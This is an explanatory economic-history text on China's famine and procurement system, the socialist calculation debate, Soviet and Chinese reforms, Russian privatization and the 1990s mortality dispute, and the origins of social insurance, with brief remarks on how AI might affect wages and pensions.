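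The new owners soon lost their farms. China's leaders also wanted heavy industry quickly, and they began their first five-year plan in 1953 with Soviet advice. That year the state took over the grain trade, and by the end of 1956 most peasants belonged to collectives. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to speed up industrialization that moved farm workers into steelmaking and construction.

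Urban workers in China still earned wages, but about 80% of the population worked in agriculture. According to *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015), rural collectives paid no wages or cash rewards for effort by the end of the 1950s. The government banned private grain stores and private markets, fed people in communal kitchens, and stopped them from moving away, so households had no other way to feed themselves if the kitchens ran out of food.

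### How procurement caused famine in China

Between 16.5 million and 45 million people died in the famine of 1959 to 1961, almost all of them in the countryside. Food production per person fell by about 15% in 1959 because of bad weather, the loss of farm labor to industry and weaker incentives to work. This drop was serious but too small to explain so many deaths. Meng and colleagues calculate that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, rural people still had an average of about 2,329 calories a day. That was more than the 1,871 needed, averaged over all ages, for heavy work and healthy child development. It was also well above the 804 they estimate as the minimum for survival, though that minimum seems low for people who had to go on farming.

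The food must therefore have been very unevenly distributed. Meng and colleagues found that death rates were higher in provinces that grew more food per person, the opposite of what usually happens in a famine in a market economy. They attribute this to how the state set its demands. It estimated each region's harvest in advance from past harvests, subtracted what the region needed to live on, and demanded the rest. Verifying a harvest could take more than a year, so the estimates usually relied on figures at least two years old.

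In their example, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tons of food. The harvest is normal four years in five and 20% smaller otherwise. The government takes a fixed amount from each region, set so that everyone gets an equal share on average.

| Tons of food | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Poor harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Expected harvest | 240 | 163 | 0 |
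| Fixed amount taken or supplied | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Left to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left to eat in a poor year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In a poor year, people in region A starve although they have grown the most food. Their harvest falls by 50 tons and region B's by only 34, but the government takes the same amounts as before. The country has 336 tons and needs 300. If the government had waited for the harvest and divided it equally, each region would have had 112 tons.

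To check this against real provinces, Meng and colleagues estimated the harvest that officials would have expected:

expected harvest = harvest two years earlier × (1 + average past growth rate)²

If a province had harvested 300 kilograms per person two years earlier and its output had been growing by 5% a year, the estimate would be about 331 kilograms per person, regardless of the actual harvest. Death rates rose with the gap between the estimate and the actual harvest. The economists calculate that inflexible procurement explains 32% to 43% of the famine deaths.

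Official harvest figures from the period are unreliable, so the researchers also estimated production from weather, land and rural population, and used the 1990 census to see how many people born around the famine had survived in each county. They found the same pattern. The more productive provinces had not pursued the Great Leap more zealously and, if anything, were less zealous. Zeal still mattered in some places, and another study attributes about 16% of the deaths to political radicalism.

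The system was inflexible partly because quotas based on local reports would have given village leaders an incentive to hide grain, which many were already doing. Others exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors, which made the estimates still worse. Politics also blocked correction. When the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, raised concerns in July 1959, other leaders dismissed them and Mao removed him from office. The government did not begin to respond systematically until the summer of 1960, after most of the deaths. It then let households cook for themselves and grow some of their own food, and in 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the villages, using up 30 million tons of reserves. It kept collective farming until the reforms that began in 1978.

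### The dispute over economic calculation

Two Austrian economists had predicted some of these difficulties. A 2010 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61*, recommends Meng and colleagues' paper as an applied study of the economists' ideas.

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Ludwig von Mises (1920) accepted that a socialist state could have money and even a market in consumer goods, where people could trade cigars for cigarettes and planners could observe the rate. But the state would own all machines and materials, so nobody would trade them and they would have no prices. Without those prices, Mises argued, planners could not tell whether it was cheaper to get power by damming a river or by extending a coal mine, since each option uses a different mixture of labor, steel and land. He conceded that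 a small household could manage without such calculations because one person could oversee everything. The clerks at Pylos also managed without prices, but they dealt with only a few industries and left most farming to the villages.

Enrico Barone had shown in 1908 that planners could in principle find the right prices by solving a huge set of equations, though he thought this impossible in practice. Oskar Lange (1936), in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, replied that nobody had to solve them. As Jacek Kochanowicz explains in his introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, Lange proposed that a planning board announce prices for inputs, and that managers minimize their costs and produce up to the point where the cost of one more unit equaled its price. The board would raise the price of any good that ran short and lower the price of any that piled up. Because the state would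 own the capital, people would live mainly on pay for their work, and incomes would be more equal. Lange suggested, only half in jest, that the planners put up a statue of Mises for making socialists face the problem.

Friedrich Hayek asked why managers would follow these rules honestly and how many inspectors it would take to check them. His best-known argument, made later in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945), was that the important facts are scattered among millions of people, who each know things like where a machine is idle or a ship is half empty. Many of these facts change quickly and are lost when officials turn them into statistics. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and users economize without having to know why. A central board would have to learn about the mine, identify every user and decide how much each should give up.

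The Soviet Union never tried Lange's scheme, so its record cannot show whether the scheme would have worked. Mises's claim that production would become pointless was too strong, because Soviet industry made steel, tanks and satellites for decades. His defenders can answer that Soviet planners copied technology and sometimes prices from market economies, which a wholly socialist world could not have done.

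Hayek's argument holds up better. Soviet managers knew more than the ministries above them and used that knowledge to their advantage, even in the defense industry. The army placed inspectors in weapons factories to check quality, but it needed the weapons and could not reject everything that was faulty. The inspectors therefore made deals with the producers, helping to falsify the quantities in return for better weapons. Growth in Soviet GDP per person slowed from 3.4% a year in the 1950s to 0.7% in the 1980s.

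Soviet economists hoped mathematics would help with planning. *Soviet Mathematics and Economic Theory in the Past Century* (2024) describes a system of models for the whole economy. The institute that developed it had strained relations with Gosplan, but some of the institute's proposals influenced planning. In a foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, Yuri Maltsev recalls a joke by one of the economists involved, Nikolai Fedorenko, that even computers would need 30,000 years to produce a complete and balanced plan for a single year. AI could greatly shorten the calculation, but it would not by itself give managers a reason to report honestly.

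Poor information only partly explains the famines. In China, slow and false reports caused much of the damage. But Soviet leaders heard about the starvation in 1931 and went on taking grain, and better reporting would not have changed their priorities. Peasants in both countries had lost the power to refuse to sell, which had protected Soviet peasants under NEP even when the government misjudged the harvest.

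### What Soviet industrialization cost and yielded

Soviet GDP per person rose by 80% between 1928 and 1940, and the output of machine tools rose twentyfold, according to *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2012). A large part of this growth came from moving people off farms. According to Zhuravskaya and colleagues, agriculture employed 87% of workers in 1928 but produced only 48% of GDP. If average productivity in each sector stayed the same, moving 10% of all workers to other sectors would raise GDP by 34%. The 2012 paper puts the farm share of workers at 74%, which would reduce the gain to about 14%, so the potential gain was large but its size is uncertain.

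*The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia* (2014), by the same four economists, examines whether the country could have industrialized without Stalin's methods. It uses a growth model with a farm sector and an industrial sector, and treats every obstacle to moving labor and capital between them as a tax. The economists estimated these implicit taxes for the tsarist and Soviet periods, then calculated how the economy would have grown under other conditions. They found that Stalin's policies helped mainly by removing the effects of monopoly in tsarist industry, but that productivity within each sector fell below its earlier trend, which cancelled the benefit. They estimate that the Soviet economy did no better than it would have if tsarist trends had continued, and much worse than it would have under conditions like those in Japan between the wars.

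In a later paper with the same title as the 2012 work, Cheremukhin and colleagues estimate that Stalin's policies left people worse off by the equivalent of 24% of their consumption from 1928 to 1940 and better off by 16% after 1941. Someone born in 1928 had a net loss of about 1%. These estimates leave out political repression and describe an average person who lived through the whole period, although millions of people did not survive it.

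Other comparisons are more favorable to Stalin's policies. If productivity under a continued NEP had grown only as slowly as under the tsars, the real Soviet economy would have matched the NEP economy by the end of the 1930s, though people would have been better off under NEP because they would have consumed more. The economic historian Robert Allen also took a more positive view of Soviet growth, but he agreed that the country would probably have done better without collectivization.

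### Who gained

Soviet factory workers gained less than the government promised in its slogans. Their real wages rose in the 1920s, but by the mid-1930s they were little higher than before the revolution. People who moved from a village to a factory usually did better than those who stayed, and city dwellers were far more likely to survive the famines. When China cut urban rations in 1960, it generally kept them above subsistence. The typical Soviet citizen's living standards improved substantially after Stalin died in 1953, and people grew taller in the first postwar decades.

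Officials gained more reliably than any other group. They decided who got scarce goods, and many had access to special shops, better housing and cars. Their position was insecure under Stalin, whose police executed about 765,000 people in 1937 and 1938, including many party and state officials. Officials could not sell their privileges or openly leave them to their children, and they lost them if they lost their posts.

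Peasants benefited only briefly from receiving land. Russian villagers divided up the landlords' estates in 1917 and 1918 and kept them for about twelve years. Most Chinese families kept their land for less than ten years, and many for only three or four. In both countries the government had the power to take back the land it had given them, and did so when it wanted the grain.

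## From central planning back to markets, 1978 to the 2000s

After Mao died in 1976, China's leaders let families farm for themselves again, and markets spread from the villages over the next twenty years. Russia freed most of its prices on one day, January 2, 1992, a week after the Soviet Union dissolved. China's economy grew by about 9% a year from the late 1970s to 2000. Russia's shrank for most of the 1990s, and death rates there rose sharply. The two countries started from such different positions that the contrast is a poor test of gradual against rapid reform, though many economists have read it as one.

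### Household contracts in Chinese farming

In late 1978, eighteen families in Xiaogang, a poor village in Anhui province, secretly agreed to divide the collective's land and farm it separately. Other villages made similar arrangements, which the national government first tolerated and then promoted. The village still owned the land, but each family farmed a plot under contract, delivered its share of the state quota and tax, and kept or sold the rest of its harvest. Extra work now raised a family's own income, which it had not done under the collectives. Villages divided the land roughly by family size, so almost every rural family received some.

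Only 1% of production teams, the village-sized groups that had farmed together, had switched to household farming by the end of 1979, but 98% had by the end of 1983, according to *Measuring the Effects of Decollectivization on China's Agricultural Growth*. Farm output grew by 9.4% a year between 1980 and 1985. *The Household Responsibility System in China's Rural Reform* (Lin 1989) calls this the fastest growth in the world at the time. Rural income per person more than doubled between 1978 and 1984.

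The government had also raised the prices it paid for crops, so the contracts were not the only possible cause of the growth in farm output. *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China* (Lin, 1992) used provincial data to separate the two effects and found that the end of collective farming accounted for about half of the growth between 1978 and 1984. Higher state prices also helped, mainly by leading farmers to use more inputs such as fertilizer. Other market reforms made little difference.

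Later researchers have argued that estimates like Lin's are too high because they leave out better seeds and other results of farm research. The collectives had also built irrigation works in the 1970s that family farmers kept using. The contracts still mattered a great deal, but farm growth slowed after 1984, as one would expect if the change in incentives had produced a large one-time gain.

### Township and village firms

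Families that farmed more efficiently had labor to spare, and many of their members found jobs in rural factories. Agriculture employed more than 70% of Chinese workers at the start of the reforms and fewer than half by 2000. Many of the new employers were township and village enterprises, firms owned by local governments. *How Reform Worked in China* (Qian, 2002) reports that there were 1.5 million of them in 1993, with 52 million workers.

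Qian attributes government ownership of new businesses during China's move toward markets to the weak position of private owners. China had no independent courts to protect them, and the national government attacked private business during political campaigns in 1983, 1987 and 1989. A township government was a safer owner because the national government depended on it to keep order, build roads and carry out family planning. The township could also expect to keep part of a firm's future profits, which gave it a reason to provide the roads and water the firm needed. In 1992 these firms reinvested 59% of their after-tax profits, and 40% went to local public spending.

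In 1993, private firms produced less than 15% of China's industrial output, while firms under local governments produced 42%. Local governments sold off many of their firms in the late 1990s, when private ownership had become safer.

### How two prices can leave nobody worse off

Under China's plan prices, city households were used to cheap rations and factories to cheap coal and steel. Freeing all prices would have taken these benefits away, so the government chose a dual-track reform. It kept existing plan quotas and rations but let people trade everything beyond them at market prices.

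Lau, Qian and Roland (1997), in *Reform Without Losers*, argued that such a reform can make an economy efficient without making anyone worse off. As an invented example, suppose the plan obliges farmers to deliver 100 sacks of grain at 10 yuan each, and city households receive those sacks as rations at the same price. The first sack costs farmers almost nothing to grow, but they have to use worse and worse land, so the hundredth costs 10 yuan and the 150th costs 15. Households would pay up to 30 yuan for the first sack, 20 for the hundredth and 15 for the 150th. More grain would be worth growing, but nobody grows it under the plan.

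| | Plan only | All prices freed | Dual track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks grown | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Price of the first 100 sacks (yuan) | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Price of the next 50 sacks (yuan) | – | 15 | 15 |
| Households' gain (yuan) | 1,500 | 1,125 | 1,625 |
| Farmers' gain (yuan) | 500 | 1,125 | 625 |
| Total gain (yuan) | 2,000 | 2,250 | 2,250 |

The households' gain is the most they would have paid for the grain minus what they did pay. The farmers' gain is their receipts minus their costs. Freeing all prices makes the country 250 yuan better off, but households lose 375 yuan. The dual track produces the same 150 sacks, because a farmer deciding whether to grow one more sack looks at the market price of 15 yuan in both cases. The old quota still only moves money between farmers and households, and each group gains 125 yuan.

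A government could also free all prices and compensate the losers with taxes and transfers, but it would have to find out who lost how much. The old plan already contains this information, and officials know how to enforce the plan.

The example assumes that the lowest-cost producers hold the quotas and that the rations go to the people who value them most. If not, trade can correct the allocation. A farmer with poor soil can buy grain on the market to meet the quota, as Chinese farmers were allowed to do, and a household that wants less grain can sell part of its ration.

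Chinese output grew much as the model predicts. Qian reports that the state bought 47.8 million tons of domestic grain in 1978 and 50.5 million in 1988, while the harvest rose from 304.8 million to 394.1 million tons. Between 1981 and 1989, planned coal deliveries rose from 329 million to 427 million tons, and market sales rose from 293 million to 628 million. Most of the increase in market sales came from small rural mines. The plan's share of steel fell from 52% to 30% between 1981 and 1990. Cities ended grain rationing in the early 1990s, by which time rations were a small part of what people ate.

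Jobs followed the same pattern. Existing state employees kept their permanent posts, while most people the state hired after 1980 got less secure contracts. A dual track therefore protects people who already hold a claim and offers newcomers only the market. Young Chinese workers could accept this because the market track had plenty of jobs. A government could probably afford to protect current employees from AI in the same way if output grew fast enough, but people just entering the workforce might be unable to make a living on the market track.

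### Diversion and profiteering

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The Transition to a Market Economy*, warned that partial reform can do harm by diverting supplies from the firms that need them most. Suppose steel is worth 25 yuan a unit to a state factory that builds railway wagons, but the government lets the factory pay only the plan price of 10. A private workshop offers 15. If the steel mill can choose its customers, it sells to the workshop, and the railways run short of wagons even though the steel would have been worth more in wagons.

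Lau and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the mill must fill its quota before it sells to anyone else. The two models therefore differ mainly in whether the state can enforce the old plan. China largely could, but after the Soviet Union began a partial reform in 1988, its ministries and republics soon stopped making deliveries that the center had ordered.

China's enforcement was far from perfect, and some people with access to state supplies, including officials, made fortunes by buying at the low state price and selling at the higher market price. Bramall, in *Chinese Transition Paths*, rejects the phrase "reform without losers" on these grounds and traces much of China's present wealth inequality to this trade. A model in which everyone gains can be accurate for the average household and still not show who gains most.

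In the summer of 1988, the government announced that it would free most of the remaining prices. People rushed to buy goods and withdraw their savings, and the government backed down. Prices rose by nearly a fifth that year. Anger at inflation and at officials' profiteering contributed to the 1989 protests in Beijing and other cities, which the army ended by killing at least several hundred people.

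### The layoffs of the late 1990s

State employees kept their protection for almost two decades. Qian calls the reform of large state firms a "miserable failure", partly because the Communist Party kept appointing their managers. By the mid-1990s many of these firms were losing money to new competitors, and from 1997 the government sold or closed small ones and cut staff at large ones. State employment fell from about 113 million in 1995 to about 72 million in 2002. Some of the workers who left retired or moved with a privatized firm, but state firms laid off around 30 million people.

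A state job had usually come with housing, medical care and a pension, so a dismissed worker could lose much more than a wage. The government told firms to set up centers that paid laid-off workers a small allowance for up to three years. Many workers over forty never found comparable work, and cities in the industrial northeast declined. But many laid-off workers kept their apartments, because the state had sold them to the occupants at low prices.

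These layoffs broke the terms on which the dual track had protected workers. Lau and colleagues' argument holds only as long as the government honors the old claims, and state employees had no independent union or court that could force it to. The delay still helped them, because by 1997 the private economy was large enough to hire some of them, as it had not been in 1980.

### Freeing prices in Russia and eastern Europe

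Shock therapy means freeing prices, cutting subsidies and opening trade at once or nearly so, usually followed by rapid privatization. Poland began on January 1, 1990, Czechoslovakia a year later, and Russia in January 1992.

Soviet wages had risen while official prices stayed fixed, so shops had little to sell and households had built up savings they could not spend. When the Russian government freed prices, they more than tripled within a month, and goods soon returned to the shops. By the end of 1992 prices were about 26 times as high as a year earlier, so 5,000 rubles of savings could buy only what 190 rubles would have bought at the start. Defenders of the policy argue that those savings had already lost much of their value because there was little to buy. But pensioners who had saved for decades bore the loss, and the government did little to compensate them.

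Prices rose quickly for several years because the central bank kept creating credit for struggling enterprises. Vladimir Popov's chapter on Russia in Cornia and Popov's *Transition and Institutions* therefore calls the program "inconsistent" shock therapy. Firms often kept workers on the books but paid them months late, or in goods. Wages were still the main way households received income, as they had been for Soviet city families, but by 1998 most Russian workers were owed back pay.

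By official figures, Russian output fell by more than 40% between 1989 and 1998. *From Soviets to Oligarchs* (Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman, 2017) argues that this overstates the collapse, because it would imply that Soviet citizens had been implausibly well off compared with western Europeans. Some of the lost output, such as weapons, was also of little use to households. The government cut weapons orders by about two-thirds in 1992. Even so, the World Bank economist Branko Milanovic found that many countries in the region lost more income, and for longer, than western countries did in the Great Depression. In the 18 countries covered by his book, *Income, Inequality, and Poverty during the Transition from Planned to Market Economy* (1998), the number of people living on less than four dollars a day rose from about 14 million to well over 100 million.

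Poland's output fell by less than a fifth and returned to its 1989 level by about 1996. The Czech Republic's output fell by around 13% and took a few years longer to recover. Russia did not regain its 1989 level until the mid-2000s. All three countries freed prices abruptly, so the speed of price liberalization cannot explain why Russia did so much worse.

Poland and the Czech Republic had several advantages. Their governments could still collect taxes, and their good prospects of joining the European Union gave politicians and investors a reason to expect stable laws. Poland also had millions of private farms, because its Communists had given up on collectivization in 1956. Its governments softened the shock with pensions, which roughly doubled as a share of national income as many people retired early. Conditions also varied within countries. Review of Democracy's *Rising inequality in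 egalitarian societies* (2021), an interview about a book on the transition, describes Hungarian cities that have done well and others where employment has probably never returned to its 1990 level.

### Vouchers and loans for shares

Privatization was a separate decision, and countries made it differently. Everyone agreed that shops and restaurants should go to private owners quickly, but large factories were harder to privatize. Advocates of speed, as summarized in The American Prospect, argued that managers and officials who stood to lose from privatization would use any delay to sabotage it. Few citizens had the savings to buy a factory, so reformers proposed giving shares away.

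Starting in October 1992, Russia gave nearly every citizen, including children, a voucher with a face value of 10,000 rubles. Holders could use the voucher to bid for shares in a firm, put it into an investment fund or sell it. Under the most popular option, a firm's managers and workers could first buy 51% of the voting shares at a low price, and outsiders could then buy part of the rest, mainly with vouchers. By mid-1994 Russia had privatized some 15,000 medium-sized and large firms. Managers usually ended up in control, because workers tended to vote with them or sell to them. Many families sold their vouchers for a few dollars, and many funds collapsed.

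The Czech voucher scheme also had problems. Investment funds collected most of the vouchers, and some managers stripped assets from the firms they controlled. Poland privatized its large firms more slowly, and most of its early growth came from new businesses. Qian notes that across eastern Europe new private firms contributed more to recovery than privatized ones, which suggests that privatizing old factories quickly mattered less than reformers believed.

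The loans-for-shares sales of 1995 were much less defensible than the vouchers. Russia's government needed money before an election that President Boris Yeltsin seemed likely to lose. A few bankers lent it about $800 million in total and received shares in a dozen major companies as security. When the government did not repay, the lenders could auction the shares, and generally arranged to sell them to themselves. Vladimir Potanin's bank gained control of Norilsk Nickel, one of the world's largest nickel producers, after lending $170 million. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank acquired the oil company Yukos, which was worth billions within a few years.

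The political scientist Daniel Treisman has argued that people exaggerate the economic importance of the scheme, since it covered few firms and many of the richest Russians made their money in other ways. It probably affected politics more than income, because it gave wealthy bankers a strong reason to keep Yeltsin in office and convinced many Russians that privatization had been theft.

### The dispute over deaths in the 1990s

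Deaths in Russia rose by 40% between 1990 and 1994, and men's life expectancy fell from 64.2 years to 57.6. Nobody seriously disputes these figures, but researchers disagree about why so many people died. Men of working age were hit hardest, mainly by heart disease, accidents, violence and alcohol poisoning, while infant mortality fell. Estimates of the total number of extra deaths vary with the years and countries covered and the assumed normal death rate. UNICEF counted 3.26 million in eastern Europe between 1990 and 1999, while others estimate 7 million in the former Soviet states alone between 1990 and 1995.

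In *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis* (2009), Stuckler, King and McKee blamed rapid privatization for the rise in deaths. They compared death rates among men aged 15 to 59 in post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. They counted a country as a mass privatizer if it privatized at least a quarter of its large state firms within two years through vouchers and giveaways to insiders. After adjusting for price liberalization, changes in income and other differences, they found that mass privatization was associated with a 12.8% rise in male death rates (confidence interval 7.9% to 17.7%). They suspected that unemployment was the main link. The association was no longer significant in countries where more than 45% of people belonged to a social organization, such as a church or a union.

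Earle and Gehlbach (2010) soon argued that the study's result depends on a few choices in the analysis. Their letter to the *Lancet*, *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?* (2010), points out that the original correlation appears only in the former Soviet Union. They recoded one measure of privatization to match its published definition, allowed one or two years for a policy to affect deaths, and let each country have its own long-term trend. Any one of these three changes greatly weakened the link, and any two removed it. Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski (2010), in *Did Mass Privatisation really increase post-Communist male mortality?*, also found problems with the data and no support for the study's claim.

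John Earle challenged the unemployment explanation too, in an article for CEPR, a network of economists. He used data on nearly every manufacturing firm that Hungary, Romania, Russia and Ukraine had inherited from socialism. Firms did not systematically cut jobs after privatization, and those that foreigners bought generally grew. But a job in Russia then did not guarantee a regular wage, so these figures cannot show that workers at privatized firms were secure.

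*The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) compares 20 Russian towns that each depended on one enterprise. In ten of them, at least 90% of the main enterprise's shares passed into private hands within two years, while in the other ten less than 50% did. The researchers matched the towns on eight characteristics, including earlier death rates, pollution and wages. Interviewers visited homes and asked residents about their parents, siblings and male partners, which gave usable histories for 12,086 men, of whom 1,190 died between 1992 and 1998.

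Men in the fast-privatizing towns were 13% more likely to die in those years (margin of error 1% to 26%), after adjustment for age, education, drinking, smoking and other factors. There was no such difference between 1985 and 1991, before privatization, or among relatives who had lived elsewhere, so it is less likely that the gap arose because the towns had different kinds of people. The estimates for women were similar in size but mostly too uncertain to count as a finding.

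Twenty towns is still a small sample, and respondents had to remember habits from two decades earlier. The estimate also leaves most of the crisis unexplained. If death rates rose by 40% across Russia, a 13% gap between the two groups of towns means that men's death rates must have risen in slowly privatizing towns too. Enterprises had provided housing, clinics and child care as well as jobs, and local governments could not afford to replace these services, so privatization may have harmed even people who kept their jobs.

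Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller (2013), in *The end of the Soviet Union's anti-alcohol campaign*, proposed a very different cause. From 1985 to 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev restricted the sale of alcohol, and official sales fell by as much as two-thirds. Death rates dropped abruptly, rose again as the campaign lapsed, and later returned to roughly their long-run trend. On this account many of the men who died in the early 1990s would have died some years earlier if the campaign had not briefly saved them. In simplified form, the economists' equation is

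deaths in a region = β for each year · (drinking before the campaign × year) + region effect + year effect + error

If the anti-alcohol campaign affected mortality, death rates should have fallen more in heavy-drinking regions while it ran and risen more there afterwards. The economists found both patterns. They estimate that the campaign prevented about 400,000 deaths a year, and controlling for employment and privatization did not change the result. Mortality also dipped and then surged in other Soviet republics, but not in Poland and the Czech Republic, which had no campaign.

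Azarova, Scheiring and colleagues (2021) reran this analysis in *Did Alcohol Policy Really Cause the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis?* and found that the result depended on a group of eastern regions with about a fifth of Russia's people. For those regions, their model implies that the campaign saved about 13,000 lives and that there were 675,000 extra deaths from 1992 to 1995, far too many to be deaths the campaign had postponed. In a sample of 534 towns in European Russia, deaths did not follow the predicted pattern. They also note that Hungary never had such a campaign, yet its death rate for men aged 35 to 39 was 45% higher in 1994 than in 1988.

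Their reply also has a weakness. They chose the eastern group partly by checking which regions influenced the result most, and splitting the data that way is likely to weaken almost any finding. Elsewhere in Russia, heavy-drinking regions still had fewer deaths during the campaign and more in 1994 and 1995.

Alcohol and economic reform are also harder to separate than the dispute implies. *The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy in Russia in 1965–2017* describes how the state abolished its controls on alcohol almost overnight, and kiosks sold cheap spirits just as people were losing jobs, savings and wages. Ending the controls was part of the move to markets. Most likely, heavy drinking was the immediate cause of many deaths, and cheap alcohol and economic distress both contributed to the drinking. Rapid privatization probably added some deaths, but the cross-country figure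 of 12.8% is not reliable enough to show how many.

In Poland and the Czech Republic, death rates fell steadily through the 1990s and 2000s, according to *Between 'Pioneers' of the Cardiovascular Revolution and Its 'Late Followers'*. The Czechs had privatized with vouchers and the Poles had freed prices in a day, so neither policy always causes a mortality crisis.

### Who gained

In Russia, private owners replaced the state as the holders of most wealth. In a summary for VoxEU, Novokmet and colleagues report that public wealth fell from about 300% of national income in 1990 to less than 100% in 2015, while private wealth rose from a little over 100% to more than 350%. Most of the shift took place by 1995. Housing made up a large part of it, because tenants could generally take ownership of their apartments for free. Ordinary families received no other valuable asset and gained little from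 the privatization of companies. The recorded financial assets of all Russian households never exceeded about 80% of a year's national income, and rich Russians held roughly as much again offshore.

Income also became far more unequal. The estimates use tax records to correct household surveys, which tend to miss the rich. The richest tenth's share of income rose from less than 25% in 1990–91 to more than 45% in 2015, and the top 1%'s share rose from less than 5% to between 20% and 25%. The poorer half of the population received about 30% of income at the start, less than 10% in the mid-1990s and about 18% in 2015. Average income per adult grew by 41% between 1989 and 2016, but these figures imply that the poorer half had about 15% less income in the mid-2010s than when the Soviet Union ended.

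The comparison somewhat understates Soviet inequality. Novokmet and colleagues call the period's income equality partly artificial, and officials' privileges did not count as income. They also warn that the Russian data are poor. But the top 1% gained much more in Russia than in Poland, Hungary or the Czech Republic, so ending central planning did not by itself require income to become as concentrated as it did in Russia.

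Inequality also grew in China, but there the incomes of the poor rose. A parallel study by Thomas Piketty and colleagues found that the share of income going to the poorer half of the population fell from about 27% in 1978 to 15% in 2015, while that half's real income rose roughly fivefold. Qian reports that the number of people in absolute poverty fell from more than 250 million to about 50 million by the end of the 1990s.

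In *For Whom the Wall Fell?* (The Globalist, 2014), Milanovic judged that only one in ten people in the transition countries of the former Soviet bloc had seen a successful change to capitalism and more democracy. His standard was demanding because it required both growth and democracy, and several countries have grown since he wrote. The result is still poor for a change that its supporters had expected to benefit almost everyone within a few years.

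### Why China's starting point matters

When China began its reforms, the state employed about 75 million people, less than a fifth of the labor force. Township factories could hire farmers whose work added little to the harvest, without any state factory having to close. In Russia, only about one worker in seven was in agriculture, and nearly everyone worked for the state or a collective farm. New firms there had to draw workers from existing enterprises, many of which made goods that nobody would buy at market prices. China could postpone shrinking state industry for two decades, but for Russia it was the main task from the beginning.

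Chinese farm families also had less to lose than Soviet ones by returning to family farming, since most had no state pension. By the 1980s, Soviet farm workers had regular wages and pensions, and few accepted when Gorbachev offered them land to lease.

Vietnam helps separate the effect of these conditions from that of gradual reform. It was as rural as China and freed most prices almost at once in 1989, yet its economy kept growing. This fits the view that a large farm population mattered more than the pace of reform. Fan and Woo (2009), in *The Parallel Partial Progression (PPP) Approach to Institutional Transformation in Transition Economies*, also reject the claim that China grew because it reformed in the right order.

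The other condition for the dual track was a state whose officials could still make a mill deliver its quota and a shop honor a ration card. By late 1991 the Soviet central government could do neither, because the republics were keeping goods for themselves and Russia had banned the Communist Party, which had enforced the plan. Russia's reformers therefore could not have copied China's method in 1992, though a Soviet government might have tried it several years earlier. The Chinese state that was strong enough to protect rations in the 1980s also shot protesters in 1989 and dismissed tens of millions of its own workers a decade later.

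## Social insurance and land reform within market economies

While the Soviet Union and China were doing away with markets, other countries kept them and made households less dependent on selling labor. European governments built up social insurance, in which workers and employers pay contributions and people who are sick, old or out of work draw benefits. After the Second World War, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan moved farmland from landlords to the tenants who worked it. These reforms changed who had a claim on output without putting the state in charge of production.

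### From Bismarck to Beveridge

Germany's chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, set up the first national system of social insurance. An 1883 law made low-paid workers join a health insurance fund. They paid two-thirds of the contributions and their employers paid the rest, according to the Deutschlandmuseum, a history museum in Berlin. Sick workers got medical care and half pay for up to thirteen weeks. Accident insurance followed in 1884 and pensions in 1889. The pension scheme cost 1.7% of wages, according to the Deutschlandmuseum's *The origin of statutory retirement insurance*, and paid out only from age 70, while average life expectancy was about 40. Frequent childhood deaths lowered that average, so an adult worker's chances of collecting a pension were better than it suggests, though still poor.

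Bismarck wanted social insurance to draw workers away from the socialists, whose organizations he had banned in 1878. *Bismarck and the social question* describes his policy as opportunist and more political than social. He did not mind critics calling it socialism, and told parliament in 1881 to "call it socialism or whatever you like," according to the US Social Security Administration's *Otto von Bismarck*. The policy failed to weaken the socialists, whose share of the vote rose from 6% in 1881 to 35% in 1912. But the insurance lasted, and while about 10% of Germans had health insurance at the start, according to *The German healthcare system*, nearly all have it now.

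In 1942 the British economist William Beveridge proposed that everyone pay the same contribution and receive the same benefit, enough to live on, when they were old, sick or unemployed. Parliament enacted most of the plan between 1945 and 1948 and paid for the new National Health Service mainly out of general taxes. The contribution had to be small enough for the lowest-paid worker to afford, which kept benefits low, and many pensioners still needed means-tested help.

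Public social spending covers pensions, health care, housing support and benefits for families and the unemployed, but not schools. Lindert, in *Social spending and the welfare state*, estimates that it fell in Britain from 2.66% of GDP in 1820, under the old Poor Law, to 0.86% in 1880. No country spent more than 20% before the 1960s. The average for 17 rich countries rose from 7.9% in 1960 to 17.9% in 2000, according to the OECD's *Social spending*, and Austria, Finland and France each spent just over 30% in 2024. Private charity had almost never exceeded 1% of national income before 1820, so governments did more than take over the work of charities. Lindert also finds a long shift from public investment in the young toward support for the old. Working-age adults therefore have a weaker claim on these budgets than the totals suggest.

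### Insurance claims that depend on wages

Most of these claims still come from wages. Germany's pension formula, slightly simplified, is

monthly pension = earnings points × value of a point

Each year, workers earn points equal to their pay divided by the average pay. In late 2025 a point was worth 40.79 euros a month, so 45 years at the average wage gave a monthly pension of about 1,836 euros, and ten years gave about 408.

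If AI halved everyone's pay, workers would go on earning the same number of points, because the average would fall too. But contributions, a fixed percentage of pay, would bring in half as much, and the government would have to cut the value of a point, raise the contribution rate or find the money elsewhere. If AI instead eliminated some jobs and left others alone, the people who lost work would eventually stop earning points. Germany's unemployment insurance usually replaces 60% of previous take-home pay for up to a year, or longer for older workers, and it pays nothing to young people who have never had a job.

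Governments also depend on wages for revenue. Social contributions supplied 25.5% of tax revenue in the average OECD country in 2023, and personal income tax another 23.7%, according to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025*. Most of that comes from pay, although income tax also falls on pensions and investment income. Average tax revenue across the OECD reached a record 34.1% of GDP in 2024, and the OECD (2025) attributes the increase to taxes on labor.

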